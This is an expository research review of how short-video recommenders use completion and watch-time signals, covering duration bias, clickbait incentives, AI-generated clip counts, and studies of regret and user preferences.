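Ranking by watch time also did little to spare viewers from videos they disliked. Zheng and colleagues counted the recommended videos that people had abandoned within two seconds. There were 3,850 with random recommendations and 3,679 with a rule that always put the longest videos first. The seven trained models had between 3,515 and 3,568, only 7% to 9% fewer than random recommendations. The model with the fewest early exits also had the least watch time of the seven.

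The bias also affects uploaders. The team split them into two equal groups by average video length. When one model ranked by predicted watch time, the group that made longer videos received more than 80% of the recommendations.

These figures probably overstate what happens in a working feed. The models predicted only watch time, whereas a company's ranking score combines many predictions. Zhang and colleagues note that Kuaishou's own framework also predicts whether a viewer will finish a video, and that prediction should favour shorter ones. Zheng and colleagues left live testing to future work, so they could not see how viewers would react to a feed of mostly one-minute videos.

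Quan and colleagues found that the last video someone watches before leaving WeChat tends to be longer than the others. They interpret this as fatigue, and the finding has been used to argue that long videos drive people away. A simpler explanation is that long videos take up more of a person's time. Suppose a feed alternates between 10-second and 50-second videos, and a person watches each one in full until they leave at a random moment. They will be in the middle of a 50-second video five times out of six, even if long videos do not tire them.

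### Live tests that leave out video length

Since 2023, engineers at Kuaishou, ByteDance and YouTube have published live tests of rankings that correct for video length. They measured outcomes that matter to the business, and none of them published the lengths of the videos people were shown.

Kuaishou's test comes closest to isolating the effect of a label. For five days, Zhang and colleagues ran several ranking systems in two parts of the app and compared each with an older method that YouTube had developed. One system labelled each play by its watch-time percentile among all plays, which favours long videos. Another stopped favouring them by calculating the percentile only among plays of videos of similar length. The first raised total watch time by 0.69% in one part of the app and 0.65% in the other. The second raised it by 1.05% and 1.08%, and people also used the app more. However,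 the test concerned watch time, so it is only weak evidence of what would happen if a service adjusted a completion label.

At ByteDance, Liu and colleagues replaced the production ranking with models trained on percentile labels. One model compared each play with other people's plays of the same video. The number of videos watched rose by 0.26% but total watch time rose by only 0.06%, so the time spent per video fell by about 0.2%. The finish rate rose by 0.75%. A slightly shorter mix of videos would produce this pattern. A second model compared each play with the same person's plays of other videos of similar length. The finish rate rose by 1.33% and the time per video rose by about 0.2%, which looks more like better matching. All of these changes are small, and the team published no margins of error. They also didn't report the average length of the videos shown, which would have settled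 whether the mix became shorter.

The newest test, from YouTube Shorts, provides only thin evidence for Chang and colleagues' conclusion, described earlier, that the existing model exploits the high completion rates of short videos. The new model's PR-AUC for predicting completion was higher by an average of 0.0032 on videos longer than 60 seconds and lower by 0.0053 on shorter ones. In a 14-day live test, the new model raised YouTube's main measure of viewer enjoyment by 2.67%. Its consumption score stays roughly flat as videos get longer, while predicted watch time rises. But we can't tell from this which videos people ended up seeing, because YouTube combines the score with other signals.

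| Live test | What changed | What the team published about length |
|---|---|---|
| Dzhoha and colleagues, Zalando | The whole model for choosing candidates | A strong bias towards short videos, then a large reduction, without figures |
| Zhang and colleagues, Kuaishou | Watch-time labels, with and without adjustment for length | Nothing |
| Liu and colleagues, ByteDance | The ranking model and its watch-time labels | Nothing |
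| Chang and colleagues, YouTube Shorts | The model for an early scoring stage | Scores by video length, but not the lengths shown |

### What a direct test would need

The way the label is defined explains well whether a recommender favours short or long videos. ShareChat's plays favoured one or the other depending on how the engineers defined success, and the WeChat models stopped crowding their lists with one-minute videos when only the target changed. The strength of the bias in a particular app also depends on the weight the company gives completion, the other predictions in the score and the videos people upload. If creators start making shorter videos, for example, the videos in the feed get shorter even if the ranking method stays the same.

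No published live experiment has changed only the completion label. A company could run one by randomly assigning users to two rankings, one using an ordinary 50% completion label and the other a label adjusted for video length, and publishing the lengths of the videos each group saw.

Such an experiment would need to rescale the weight on completion, because changing the label also changes the size of the predictions. If 40% of plays pass the old label and 20% pass the new one, completion contributes about half as many points to the ranking score at the same weight. The test would then mix the effect of a fairer label with the effect of making completion less important. Each group's model would also have to learn only from its own group's plays. If the two models trained on a shared log, each would learn partly from videos the other had chosen, and the experiment would miss any effect that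 builds up through retraining.

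## Why does the signal reward clickbait, and how do video makers adapt?

Clickbait promises more than it delivers. On a site that shows a list of videos, the title and thumbnail make the promise. In an autoplay feed, the opening seconds make it, for example with a caption announcing a shocking ending over an ordinary scene. A video of any length can be honest or misleading. Completion thresholds favour short videos even if every video is honest, so the advantage of a false promise needs a separate explanation.

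### How a short clip outruns the viewer's disappointment

Suppose a viewer needs 7 seconds to see that a video is empty, and then swipes away. In a 12-second clip, a 50% completion threshold falls at 6 seconds, so the play counts as a success. In a 2-minute video with the same opening, the threshold falls at 60 seconds, so the play counts as a failure even though the viewer leaves at the same moment and is equally annoyed.

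If viewers realise a video is clickbait and leave after s seconds, it passes a completion threshold q only if its length is at most s/q. If they leave after 7 seconds, for example, a clickbait video can be up to 28 seconds long and still pass a 25% threshold, but only 14 seconds at 50% and 7 seconds at 100%.

An honest 12-second clip can pass the threshold too, but a misleading one keeps more viewers past the opening. In the invented figures below, 70 of 100 viewers stay after a false promise, and all of them leave at 7 seconds. Only 40 stay after an honest opening. They all finish the short video, and they watch the long one for 50 seconds on average.

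| Video | Reaches 50% | Reaches the end | Average watch time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 seconds, false promise | 70% | 0% | 4.9 seconds |
| 12 seconds, honest | 40% | 40% | 4.8 seconds |
| 2 minutes, false promise | 0% | 0% | 4.9 seconds |
| 2 minutes, honest | 15% | 5% | 20 seconds |

The 50% label ranks the honest video above the misleading one when both are 2 minutes long, but below it when both are 12 seconds long. Watch time barely separates the two 12-second clips, because the honest one is too short to gather much more of it. A 100% threshold ranks both pairs correctly in this example, but a maker can defeat it by holding back the reveal until the last second. Makers can therefore exploit a completion threshold by shortening the video or by delaying the point at which viewers are disappointed.

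The argument depends on how long viewers take to notice that a clip is misleading. If they notice and leave after 2 seconds, any misleading clip longer than 4 seconds fails a 50% completion threshold. Chang and colleagues cite earlier research that separates watch time driven by interest from the time viewers take to recognise that they are not interested, so engineers treat the delay as real, but its typical length for misleading clips is unclear. *You Don't Bring Me Flowers* analyses Kuaishou data in which the videos that viewers reported or asked not to see again were most often 7 to 12 seconds long. Half of such a video takes 3.5 to 6 seconds, so a delay of a few seconds would be enough for a misleading one to pass the threshold.

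### Does the disappointment lower the score elsewhere?

A ranking score usually has other terms, and a disappointed viewer might lower one of them, most obviously the one for skips. But a system that counts a skip only when someone leaves in the first moments would miss a viewer who leaves after 7 seconds. Even within YouTube Shorts, the two models that Chang and colleagues compared define a skip differently.

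Explicit rejection is clearer evidence, but it is rare. About 29% of the Kuaishou users in the dataset rejected or reported any video during a month in 2022. Within that group, 60% did so for fewer than one in 1,000 of the videos they saw, and 96% for fewer than one in 100.

Rare signals can still affect the ranking if a company gives them enough weight. In the example above, the misleading 12-second clip leads the honest one by 30 percentage points on completion. If 1% of viewers reject the misleading clip and nobody rejects the honest one, a rejection has to lower a clip's score by more than 30 times what a completion adds for the honest clip to rank higher.

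In the Kuaishou data, the videos that viewers rejected had the same distribution of watch ratios as the rest, so viewing behaviour did not reveal the rejection. Among videos that people saw twice, those rejected only on the second showing got an average of 10.7 seconds of watch time on that showing, against 10.5 seconds for those never rejected. People reject videos for many reasons besides a broken promise, so this is indirect evidence about clickbait, but it does show that a video can be unwanted without being watched any less.

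In *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, accounts watched each video before rejecting it with TikTok's "Not Interested" button, yet the topic still shrank in their feeds. An explicit rejection can therefore outweigh the viewing that came before it. However, the button sits behind the share menu or a long press, and once accounts went back to watching the topic, it often took over their feeds again. The audit also concerned topics, so it does not show whether TikTok's system can distinguish someone who dislikes cooking videos from someone who rejects a misleading cooking clip but may want more cooking.

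Rewarding comments can favour clickbait. *Towards Reliable Online Clickbait Video Detection* (2019) detects clickbait using the complaints and sarcastic remarks that its viewers tend to leave. In a score like TikTok's leaked formula, which adds points for predicted comments, a video expected to draw complaints would score higher unless another part of the system accounts for their tone.

Chang and colleagues built their YouTube Shorts model partly to avoid this mistake. It estimates how likely a viewer is to react and, separately, how likely the reaction is to be positive, and the ranking score leaves out the first estimate. On the second estimate, liked plays and plays with explicit negative feedback were 1.7 to 2 standard deviations apart. So a company can recognise disappointment when viewers express it. But when a viewer silently swipes away after 7 seconds of a 12-second clip, the system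 records little more than a completed play.

### A model of quality and tricks

How much clickbait a feed contains also depends on what makers choose to produce. Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, analyse that choice as a game. Two or more creators each make one item and decide how much to invest in quality, Q, and how much to use "gaming tricks", G, which attract engagement but make the item worse for the viewer. In the simplest version:

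- making the item costs Q + γG, where γ is less than 1, so tricks are cheaper than quality;
- the item's engagement is Q + G, so the platform cannot distinguish the two;
- the viewer's benefit is Q − G/t + α, where t is the viewer's tolerance for tricks and α is the value of an item that took no effort.

The platform shows each viewer the item with the most engagement, excluding any items that would give that viewer a negative benefit. The creator of the item shown earns 1, minus costs.

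Suppose t and α are both 1 and tricks are free. One creator spends 0.3 on quality and uses no tricks, which gives an engagement of 0.3 and a viewer benefit of 1.3. A rival spends the same 0.3 on quality and adds tricks worth 1.3, which raises engagement to 1.6 and reduces the viewer's benefit to zero. The platform therefore shows the rival's item. A rival can do this to any creator whose item gives the viewer a benefit above zero.

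In a Nash equilibrium, where no creator can gain by changing strategy alone, creators either make no effort or add just enough quality to offset their clickbait tricks. Videos with more tricks also have higher quality, at least when all viewers have the same tolerance for tricks. The model therefore predicts that good videos will also have clickbait openings, whereas the usual view is that honest creators lose to those who use clickbait.

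Immorlica and colleagues compare ranking by engagement with two other rules. One picks at random among the items with a non-negative benefit. If all viewers have the same tolerance and α is positive, they are worse off under engagement ranking than under random choice. In the example, random choice gives creators no reason to put in any effort, so viewers get the effortless item, which has a benefit of 1, whereas competition for engagement drives the benefit to zero. If α is zero or negative, viewers get no benefit under either rule. With two kinds of viewer, either rule can be better for viewers overall.

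The other rule ranks by quality alone, which is an ideal because a platform cannot observe quality directly. When viewers are alike, they consume less quality under engagement ranking than under this rule, unless tricks take no effort. Making tricks harder lowers quality further, because creators still need them to compete and have less effort left for anything else. When viewers differ widely in their tolerance for tricks, engagement ranking can even produce less engagement than quality ranking, since each creator then aims at a narrow group and puts in little effort.

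The model applies only loosely to completion. Its items have no length, and its TikTok example concerns watch time, which makers can raise with content that keeps people watching after they have stopped benefiting. Immorlica and colleagues also assume that viewers know what an item is worth to them before they consume it. In a short-video feed, people find out by watching, and a 12-second clip may have passed its completion threshold by then. The need to offer a minimum benefit, which forces creators to add quality, would be weaker there, so the problem is probably worse than in the model.

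To test the link between tricks and quality, the team used a survey in which 1,730 Twitter users answered questions about the top ten tweets in their personalised and chronological feeds. They measured tricks by how angry the tweet's author seemed, rated from 0 to 4, and quality by the number of favourites. The rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, was 0.13 in the personalised feed and 0.09 in the chronological one, and effectively zero for non-political tweets in the chronological feed. These correlations are weak, and favourites are themselves a form of engagement, so the result may show only that angry tweets attract more favourites.

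### YouTube's move from clicks to watch time

YouTube tried to reward clickbait less by changing its signal in 2012. After Cristos Goodrow took charge of search and recommendations in 2011, the team had set its algorithm to maximise clicks. According to Business Insider, views surged, but people often hopped from one poorly matched video to the next, for example when looking for Wimbledon footage.

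YouTube's *Changes to Related and Recommended Videos* (March 2012) announced that engagement, above all time watched, would become the main signal, though clicks would still count. YouTube compared the old method to recommending a television show because many people had flipped past it. Its search engine made the same change later that year. Watch time counters misleading thumbnails because it builds up after the click, once the viewer can see the video itself.

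YouTube (2012) explained its switch to watch time in a post to creators on 6 September. It mocked what the old system had encouraged ("Cleavage thumbnails, anyone?") and took longer viewing as a sign that people were happier with what they found. It also wanted to win some of the hours people spent on television, and more viewing meant more revenue for its partners. Viewing time rose immediately and the average view became longer. But watch time would be expected to rise under a system designed to increase it, and YouTube published no measure of how common misleading videos were before or after the change.

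A YouTube spokeswoman later told Fortune (2019) that the company had made the change to reduce deceptive clickbait. Critics inside and outside YouTube told the magazine that watch time had instead rewarded outlandish and offensive videos. Both accounts can be true, because a video can match its title and still be outrageous.

In the September post, YouTube wrote that some creators had responded to the new signal by shortening their videos to raise the share that people watched, while others had lengthened theirs to collect more minutes. The company warned that neither tactic would necessarily work, because its system rewarded a video's contribution to a longer viewing session. The post is good evidence that makers change the length of their videos to suit what they believe the ranking rewards, but it does not show that the tactics succeeded.

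### Padding, loops and payments

Padding makes sense under a watch-time target. If a maker stretches a 20-second video with the payoff at the end to 60 seconds, watch time per play rises when more than a third of the people who would have watched all 20 seconds stay for 60. Under a 50% completion threshold, the same stretching cannot help, because a viewer must watch 30 seconds instead of 10 for the play to count as a success. A makeover video that hides the result until the end, without getting longer, can do well on both measures if viewers are willing to wait.

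Looping lets short clips collect more watch time. A 6-second clip that plays three times before the viewer swipes collects 18 seconds. A yes-or-no completion label ignores the replays, but if a viewer takes 7 seconds to notice that the promised ending is missing, the clip has already passed even a 100% completion threshold.

Creators often advise each other to join the end of a clip to its beginning so that viewers don't notice the restart. This can raise the completion rate where replays count towards it, but its effect on a video's reach is unproven. Researchers use the term "folk theories" for beliefs like this about how an algorithm works, which users build up from one another's experience. In another example, Kapwing's *The TikTok AI Slop Report* describes a children's video whose comments are strings of meaningless letters. Kapwing claims that these comments boost the video's visibility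 but offers no test of the effect.

Payment rules give makers a reason to change video length that is separate from ranking. In 2023 TikTok introduced a payment programme for creators that covered only videos longer than one minute. A maker might therefore stretch 40 seconds of material past a minute to qualify, even though the longer video is harder to complete and may reach fewer people. If TikTok's videos get longer, that alone does not show that its ranking has stopped favouring short ones.

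### Cheap AI-made clips

AI video generators have made it cheap to act on all of these incentives at once. A speaker in a discussion from the think tank Brookings (2026) described YouTubers who teach others to earn money from children's attention with AI-made cartoons, with the advice "Just make them at scale and something will trend". If each clip has a one in 1,000 chance of taking off, a maker who uploads 1,000 clips has a 63% chance of at least one hit. Uploading in bulk works under any ranking signal, as long as the clips cost almost nothing to make.

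What video makers earn depends partly on platforms' payment rules. *Defective, Amplified, Contested* (2026), a study of how people understand AI "slop", holds the large platforms responsible for funding such material through their payments to creators. After The New York Times asked YouTube about five channels with AI videos for children, the company stopped them from earning advertising revenue and blocked them from YouTube Kids, according to The Star's reprint of the Times investigation, *How AI-generated videos are distorting your child’s YouTube feed* (2026).

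The most widely quoted count comes from the *AI Slop Report* by Kapwing, which sells online video-editing software. Kapwing opened a new YouTube account in October 2025 and recorded the first 500 Shorts in its feed. It classed 104 of them (21%) as AI-generated and 165 (33%) as "brainrot", its term for compulsive, nonsensical videos. Brainrot videos are often AI-made too, so the two percentages overlap and can't be added together.

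The 500 videos were not independent draws, because a feed adapts to what the account has watched. The margin of error on the 21%, about 4 percentage points if the draws were independent, therefore does not apply. The main uncertainty is how much the share varies between accounts, which cannot be measured from one account. Kapwing also does not report how long it watched each clip, and this would have affected what the feed showed next.

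Kapwing's May 2026 TikTok count has the same weakness. The company presents the result as three times the YouTube figure, but the two counts are seven months apart, and the TikTok definition includes compilations with AI-written scripts and AI voices.

Other investigations have sampled more carefully, though not from ordinary feeds. The New York Times reviewed more than 1,000 videos that YouTube recommended to young children, using manual checks and an AI detector, but published a percentage for only one session. AI Forensics' *AI Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025) examined top search results for 13 hashtags in three countries. *Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026) collected 10,722 posts from four platforms through keyword searches, and experts coded a random 500, most of them twice. A fifth of those 500 came from searches for AI-related terms, which raises the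 share of AI content, and the team warns against reading its figures as platform-wide rates.

The fact-checking group Science Feedback (2026) used the best sampling method. It drew 500 posts per platform in each of four European countries, giving widely viewed posts a greater chance of selection. However, the AI figures in its report, *What our second measurement says about misinformation on major platforms in Europe*, cover only posts that contained misinformation.

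| Count | Sample | Share with AI-made content |
|---|---|---|
| Kapwing, YouTube | First 500 Shorts on one new account | 21% |
| Kapwing, TikTok | First 500 videos on one new account | 59% |
| The Star | One 15-minute Shorts session after a nursery-rhyme video | Over 40% |
| AI Forensics | Top TikTok and Instagram search results for 13 hashtags | About 25% |
| Rijsbosch and colleagues | 500 posts from keyword searches on four platforms | 35%, including other kinds of manipulation |
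| Science Feedback | Misinformation posts only | 24% on TikTok, 19% on YouTube |

Together these counts make it very likely that AI-made clips are common in short-video feeds, but they don't show why. Kapwing writes that only Google can say whether the share in its YouTube feed reflects the ranking or the number of uploads. Supply is certainly large. *Measured from the feed* (2026) estimates that the AI video services with available counts produce about 6.2 billion videos a year, though many of those never reach a public feed.

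Kapwing's survey of TikTok's tag pages also suggests more than one cause. AI slop made up 57.4% of the videos Kapwing checked in the Kids category and 1.3% in Fashion. A completion rule applied equally to every category cannot produce that gap alone. Makers may find cartoons easier to generate than convincing clothes, and small children may be less likely to object to slop.

Comparing AI clips' share of uploads with their share of the videos people are offered would separate the effect of ranking from that of supply. If both were a fifth, the ranking would be neutral towards AI clips overall. TikTok had labelled 1.3 billion videos as AI-generated by November 2025, but calculating their share of uploads would require the total uploaded over the same period. Even if AI clips had a larger share of views than of uploads, completion would be only one possible reason, alongside watch time, likes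 and the popular videos that TikTok shows to new accounts.

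## Does finishing a video mean the viewer was glad to have watched it?

Finishing a video is some evidence that the viewer liked it, though weaker evidence if the video is short. A person can also enjoy a video and think afterwards that it wasted their time. Video companies survey viewers about individual videos, but most outside research comparing what people do with what they say they want is about tweets or news articles, so its findings apply to video feeds only by analogy.

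### Why a finished short video tells us less

Many methods for inferring interest from watch time give every completed play the top score, whatever the video's length. In the Kuaishou and WeChat data in *Counteracting Duration Bias in Video Recommendation via Counterfactual Watch Time*, longer completed videos drew likes and forwards from a larger share of viewers, which is evidence against scoring all completed plays equally.

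An invented example shows why this might happen. Suppose half of all viewers are interested in a video and would watch for 60 seconds on average if it were long enough. The other half would watch for 10 seconds on average. As before, staying times in each group are exponentially distributed.

| | 10-second video | 60-second video |
|---|---|---|
| Interested viewers who finish | 85% | 37% |
| Uninterested viewers who finish | 37% | 0.2% |
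| Chance that someone who finished was interested | 70% | 99% |
| Chance that someone who left early was interested | 20% | 39% |

Before the video starts, the chance that a viewer is interested is 50%. Finishing the short video raises it only to 70%, because many uninterested people finish too. But leaving the short video early is stronger evidence of disinterest than leaving the long one. For short clips, a service that learns mainly from completions is therefore relying on a less informative signal than early exits.

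The likes and forwards don't prove this explanation, because a longer video gives people more time to press the like button, and a recommender may show long videos mainly to people predicted to enjoy them. Replays are also hard to interpret. In both datasets, viewers replayed short videos more often than long ones, and for longer relative to the video's length. The paper's interpretation is that short videos often end before the viewer has had enough, but some replays may come from people who looked away while a clip looped.

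### Enjoyment and time well spent

Even a perfect measure of interest might not show whether the viewer was glad to have watched. *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* (Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment with news articles that separated actual from ideal preferences. First, 898 people rated how much they actually wanted to read each of 52 articles and how much they would ideally want to. The team then used these ratings to train models of both kinds of preference.

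Then 6,488 new participants reacted to posts about 42 of the articles, and each was recommended one of the remaining ten. One group got the article that the models predicted they would most want to read, a second got the one they would most like to want to read, and a third got a random one. Everyone read the recommended article, including people who would not have chosen it. The table covers the 2,504 people for whom the first two recommendations differed. Ratings are on a seven-point scale.

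| Outcome | Article they actually wanted | Article they ideally wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read it | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off for reading it | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt their time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |

People more often chose the article they actually wanted, and enjoyed it more, but they felt better off after reading the other one. For example, the model that recommended what people actually wanted was more likely to suggest a story about a paternity scandal, while the other model was more likely to suggest an article with personal finance tips. A behavioural signal could therefore predict enjoyment well and still favour content that people value less afterwards.

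The differences are all under one point, and each person read only one article. The experiment did not measure how much of an article people would have read if they could have stopped, which is the closest equivalent of completion. Recommending what people actually wanted still beat recommending a random article on every outcome, including whether they felt better off. Behaviour seems to be a flawed guide to what people value, but much better than no guide.

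*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) describes a similar gap among young adults. Participants built an ideal news feed for an imaginary person, prioritised accuracy and diversity, and rated the result as more satisfying and higher in quality. But choosing for someone else removes much of the temptation, so the findings may reflect people's ideals more than what they would enjoy reading.

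### What audits of Twitter and X found

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023; published in PNAS Nexus in 2025) reports an audit of Twitter's engagement-based ranking, which ordered tweets by the reactions it predicted. In February 2023, the team recruited 806 Twitter users in the United States, who installed a browser extension. The extension collected the first ten tweets that the ranking would have shown each user, and the team also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Participants then saw both sets in random order and answered questions about each tweet, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

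The table compares Twitter's ranking with the chronological feed. The unit is the standard deviation, which measures how much the answers vary.

| Outcome | Difference under Twitter's ranking |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweet | +0.47 |
| Hostility towards a political out-group | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other political side | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see tweets like it, all tweets | +0.06 |
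| Wanting to see tweets like it, political tweets only | −0.18 |

Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the service with the engagement ranking. But they preferred its tweets only slightly overall, and for political tweets they preferred the chronological feed, which suggests that time spent doesn't reliably show what people want. Readers also reported feeling more of every emotion the team measured with it, including happiness, so the engagement ranking did not simply make people miserable.

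This evidence comes from text and does not isolate the effect of viewing. Twitter's ranking in April 2023 combined predictions of ten behaviours, including watching an embedded video and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes. The audit could not separate the effects of these two from those of replies or retweets. The participants were also younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in a 2020 national survey.

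Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, studied which behaviours might cause such a gap. They surveyed 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) about 19 basic values, such as caring for others and respect for tradition. They then used a language model to identify the values expressed in posts from accounts each person followed, and checked which of those posts X's ranking promoted.

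The values in posts from followed accounts correlated moderately with people's own values (average rank correlation 0.30), but the values that the ranking promoted correlated negatively with them (−0.15). The negative correlation was stronger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a replication the Republican figure was slightly positive.

Some reactions matched people's values much better than others:

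| Reaction | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Reposting | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Liking | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Replying | −0.07 | 0.06 |

People sometimes reply in order to argue, and X has given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Epstein and colleagues suggest that Democrats reply to posts that clash with their values and then receive more of them, but they have not tested whether this causes the mismatch between Democrats' values and their feeds. Their evidence on replies is also thin, because only about 65 (6.8%) of the 961 reactions they analysed were replies, and all the reactions came from 149 people.

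According to *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), a summary from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with. The figures above don't support such a general claim, because people's likes and reposts fit their values.

Epstein and colleagues did not test whether the time people spend on a post fits their values. Completion plausibly fits people's values less well than likes do, since watching takes less deliberate effort than reposting, and someone can finish a video because it annoys them, just as they can reply to a tweet for that reason.

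### How more viewing can mean less benefit

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, offer a mathematical explanation of why people might spend a long time on a feed and regret it. They compare the feed to a bowl of crisps at a party. A host who sees an empty bowl may conclude that the guests want more, although some would prefer the host to take the bowl away.

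In the model, each person makes decisions in two ways. One is impulsive, and responds only to the current item. The other is reflective, and weighs the item against other uses of the person's time. The model has four quantities:

- v is the average value of an item to the person's reflective side while it is still interested;
- W is the value of what the person could do instead of consuming one item;
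- q is the chance, after each item, that the reflective side is still interested;
- p is the chance that an item triggers the impulse to continue to the next one, which the paper calls "moreishness".

A session has two phases. While the reflective side is interested, the person gains v − W per item, for an average of 1/(1 − q) items. Once that interest ends, the person keeps going only on impulse, for an average of p/(1 − p) further items. Each of these costs W and brings no value. Adding the phases gives

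expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The reflective side also decides whether to open the app, and opens it only if the expected benefit is not negative. The numbers below are invented, with v = 1.5 and W = 1.

| Feed | q | p | Items per session | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.90 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| More lasting interest | 0.93 | 0 | 14 | 7 |
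| More impulsive scrolling | 0.90 | 0.80 | 14 | 1 |
| Still more impulsive scrolling | 0.90 | 0.833 | 15 | 0 |
| Too much impulsive scrolling | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |

The second and third feeds both lengthen the average session from 10 items to 14. One raises the user's benefit and the other removes most of it, but a company that measures only session length can't tell them apart. If the company keeps increasing p, sessions get longer until the user suddenly stops opening the app. In this version of the model, the feed with the longest sessions gives the user no benefit.

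Moreishness is not always harmful. Suppose items that are harder to put down are also more valuable, so that v = 1.5 + p, with q still at 0.90. Raising p from 0 to 0.68 then lengthens the average session from 10 items to about 12 and nearly doubles the benefit, from 5 to 9.7. Raising p further reduces the benefit, which reaches zero when sessions average about 24 items. So a company that sees longer sessions after a change may have helped its users or harmed them, depending on the value of p it started from.

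The model is about session length, but completion is ambiguous in the same way. If the person in the third row finishes every video, 4 of their 14 completions come from the phase that brings no value, and the log contains nothing to distinguish those 4 from the other 10.

Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the company wants to benefit its users and is misled only by its data. Their result shows what could happen, but not how often it does. They also treat what people want on reflection as what they really want, which not everyone will accept, since people sometimes feel guilty about harmless pleasures. Many people also open apps out of habit, and if impulse governs that choice too, they could keep returning to a feed that leaves them worse off.

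### Regret after a session

If the model is right, regret should depend less on how long a session lasts than on how far it runs past the point where the person wanted to stop. *Before You Scroll Again* (Ahmed, Enkmann and colleagues, 2026) found this pattern in a week-long study that surveyed 21 people, mostly students, about 1,445 social media sessions. The gap between intended and actual time predicted regret about twice as strongly as session length did (coefficients of 0.76 and 0.36). With both in one statistical model, the coefficient for length fell to 0.18, and the gap remained the stronger predictor.

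Regret was also higher at night and after using productivity apps. This fits the role of W in the model, because people give up more by scrolling when it replaces sleep or work. Suppose the third feed in the table reaches someone waiting for a bus, who has little else to do, so W is 0.2 instead of 1. The session still averages 14 items, but the benefit rises from 1 to 12.2. The same viewing record can therefore come from someone who is glad they watched or someone who regrets it.

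The participants judged the gap themselves, and someone who regrets a session may be more likely to say they meant to stop earlier. The study also covered social media in general, so it can't isolate the effect of short videos.

For *What Social Media Use Do People Regret?*, Guo, Fu and colleagues (2024) used software that took a screenshot every five seconds for a week on the phones of 17 Android users. At the end of each day, the participants marked which sessions they regretted. The team then used a language model to classify 34,313 screenshots. Participants most regretted viewing algorithmically recommended content and comments, and they regretted unintended use more than use with a purpose. Session length was also a significant predictor of regret, whereas in an earlier study of 86,402 app sessions, cited by Ahmed and colleagues, length predicted neither how meaningful nor how problematic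 a session felt.

There is less evidence about video specifically. *Binge-watching on TikTok vs Netflix* (2026) surveyed 415 people and found that long sessions of short videos were associated with more negative self-evaluations and lower well-being than long sessions of series or films. People who already feel low may choose short videos, so the survey can't show which caused which. *Losing Track of Time on TikTok?* (Jiang, Yan and Yang, 2025) reports a laboratory experiment in which 56 students watched short videos and read articles for equal periods. The type of task had no significant effect on their estimates of the time spent, and the experiment didn't measure whether they regretted it.

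A planned experiment, registered as *Algorithms and Parasitic Content on Social Media*, would test the link more directly. Participants will watch a stream of up to 40 videos for ten minutes, skipping and replaying as they like. The researchers will use watch time to see whether people manage to avoid the kinds of videos they said they wanted to exclude, such as weight-loss content.

Studies of whole sessions also don't show how people felt about each video. Someone might finish 40 clips, mildly enjoy each one, and still regret the half-hour. Completion would then be a fair guide to whether they liked each clip, but not to whether they were glad to have spent the time, and better labels for individual videos would not fix that.

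### Can viewers correct the record?

If viewing is an ambiguous signal, one remedy is to let people overrule it. The audit *When 'For You' Isn't For You* tested how well this works on TikTok. Besides the cooking experiment described earlier, the team ran five similar experiments each on cooking, fitness and sports betting. Over 200 videos, the copied accounts either skipped the topic or rejected it with the "Not Interested" button. The button reduced videos on the topic significantly more than skipping did in 10 of the 15 runs, and the two worked about equally well in the other five.

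Next, some of the accounts began watching the topic again, while their twins kept rejecting it. The team counted a relapse when an account that had resumed watching received significantly more videos on the topic than its twin.

| Topic | Relapses after skipping | Relapses after "Not Interested" |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 5 of 5 runs | 2 of 5 runs |
| Fitness | 4 of 5 runs | 2 of 5 runs |
| Sports betting | 2 of 5 runs | 1 of 5 runs |

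Explicit rejection gave more lasting protection than skipping, but in a third of the runs renewed watching outweighed it. Whether this is a fault depends on the person. Someone who starts watching cooking videos again has probably changed their mind, but TikTok's system gets the same signal from someone trying to stop gambling who watches a few betting clips. That person may be giving in to an impulse, and would want the earlier rejection to count for more.

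The accounts were simpler than real users. They liked nothing, followed nobody and did not develop a new interest to replace the old one. Results of this kind also go out of date. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) repeated earlier audits after three years and found that the situation had changed significantly. Small differences in how users were simulated also affected the results, and TikTok's data about the accounts suggested that the system may ignore explicit actions in some set-ups.

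### The case for learning from viewing

Companies have good reasons to keep using viewing signals, one being that they are more plentiful than explicit reactions. A recommender that relied only on stated preferences would have very little information about most of its users and almost none about a new video.

Viewing also seems harder to fake than liking because it takes a person time, but short clips weaken this protection. In an hour, one person can finish a 10-second clip 360 times but a 60-second video only 60 times. Software can fake views without spending that time. The TikTok audit copied accounts by sending TikTok's servers records of viewing without playing the videos. In a test, four copies received about as many cooking videos as the original account. However, getting past TikTok's security took considerable work and the audit copied only a small number of accounts, so it does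 not show that faking views on a large scale would be easy.

Podcasts are a useful comparison because listeners can subscribe to a show as well as play it. *Current Challenges and Future Directions in Podcast Information Access* (2021) describes subscribing as a reliable sign of interest and notes that some signals from plays may need correcting for an episode's length. In *Recommending Podcasts for Cold-Start Users Based on Music Listening and Taste* (2020), Spotify researchers randomly assigned 800,000 people who had never played a podcast there to receive either popular shows or shows chosen using their taste in music. Over a week, the second group listened to nearly 50% more minutes and followed over 50% more shows. Better matching can therefore increase both listening and following. The test did not compare a model trained on plays with one trained on subscriptions, so it can't show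 which is the better target.

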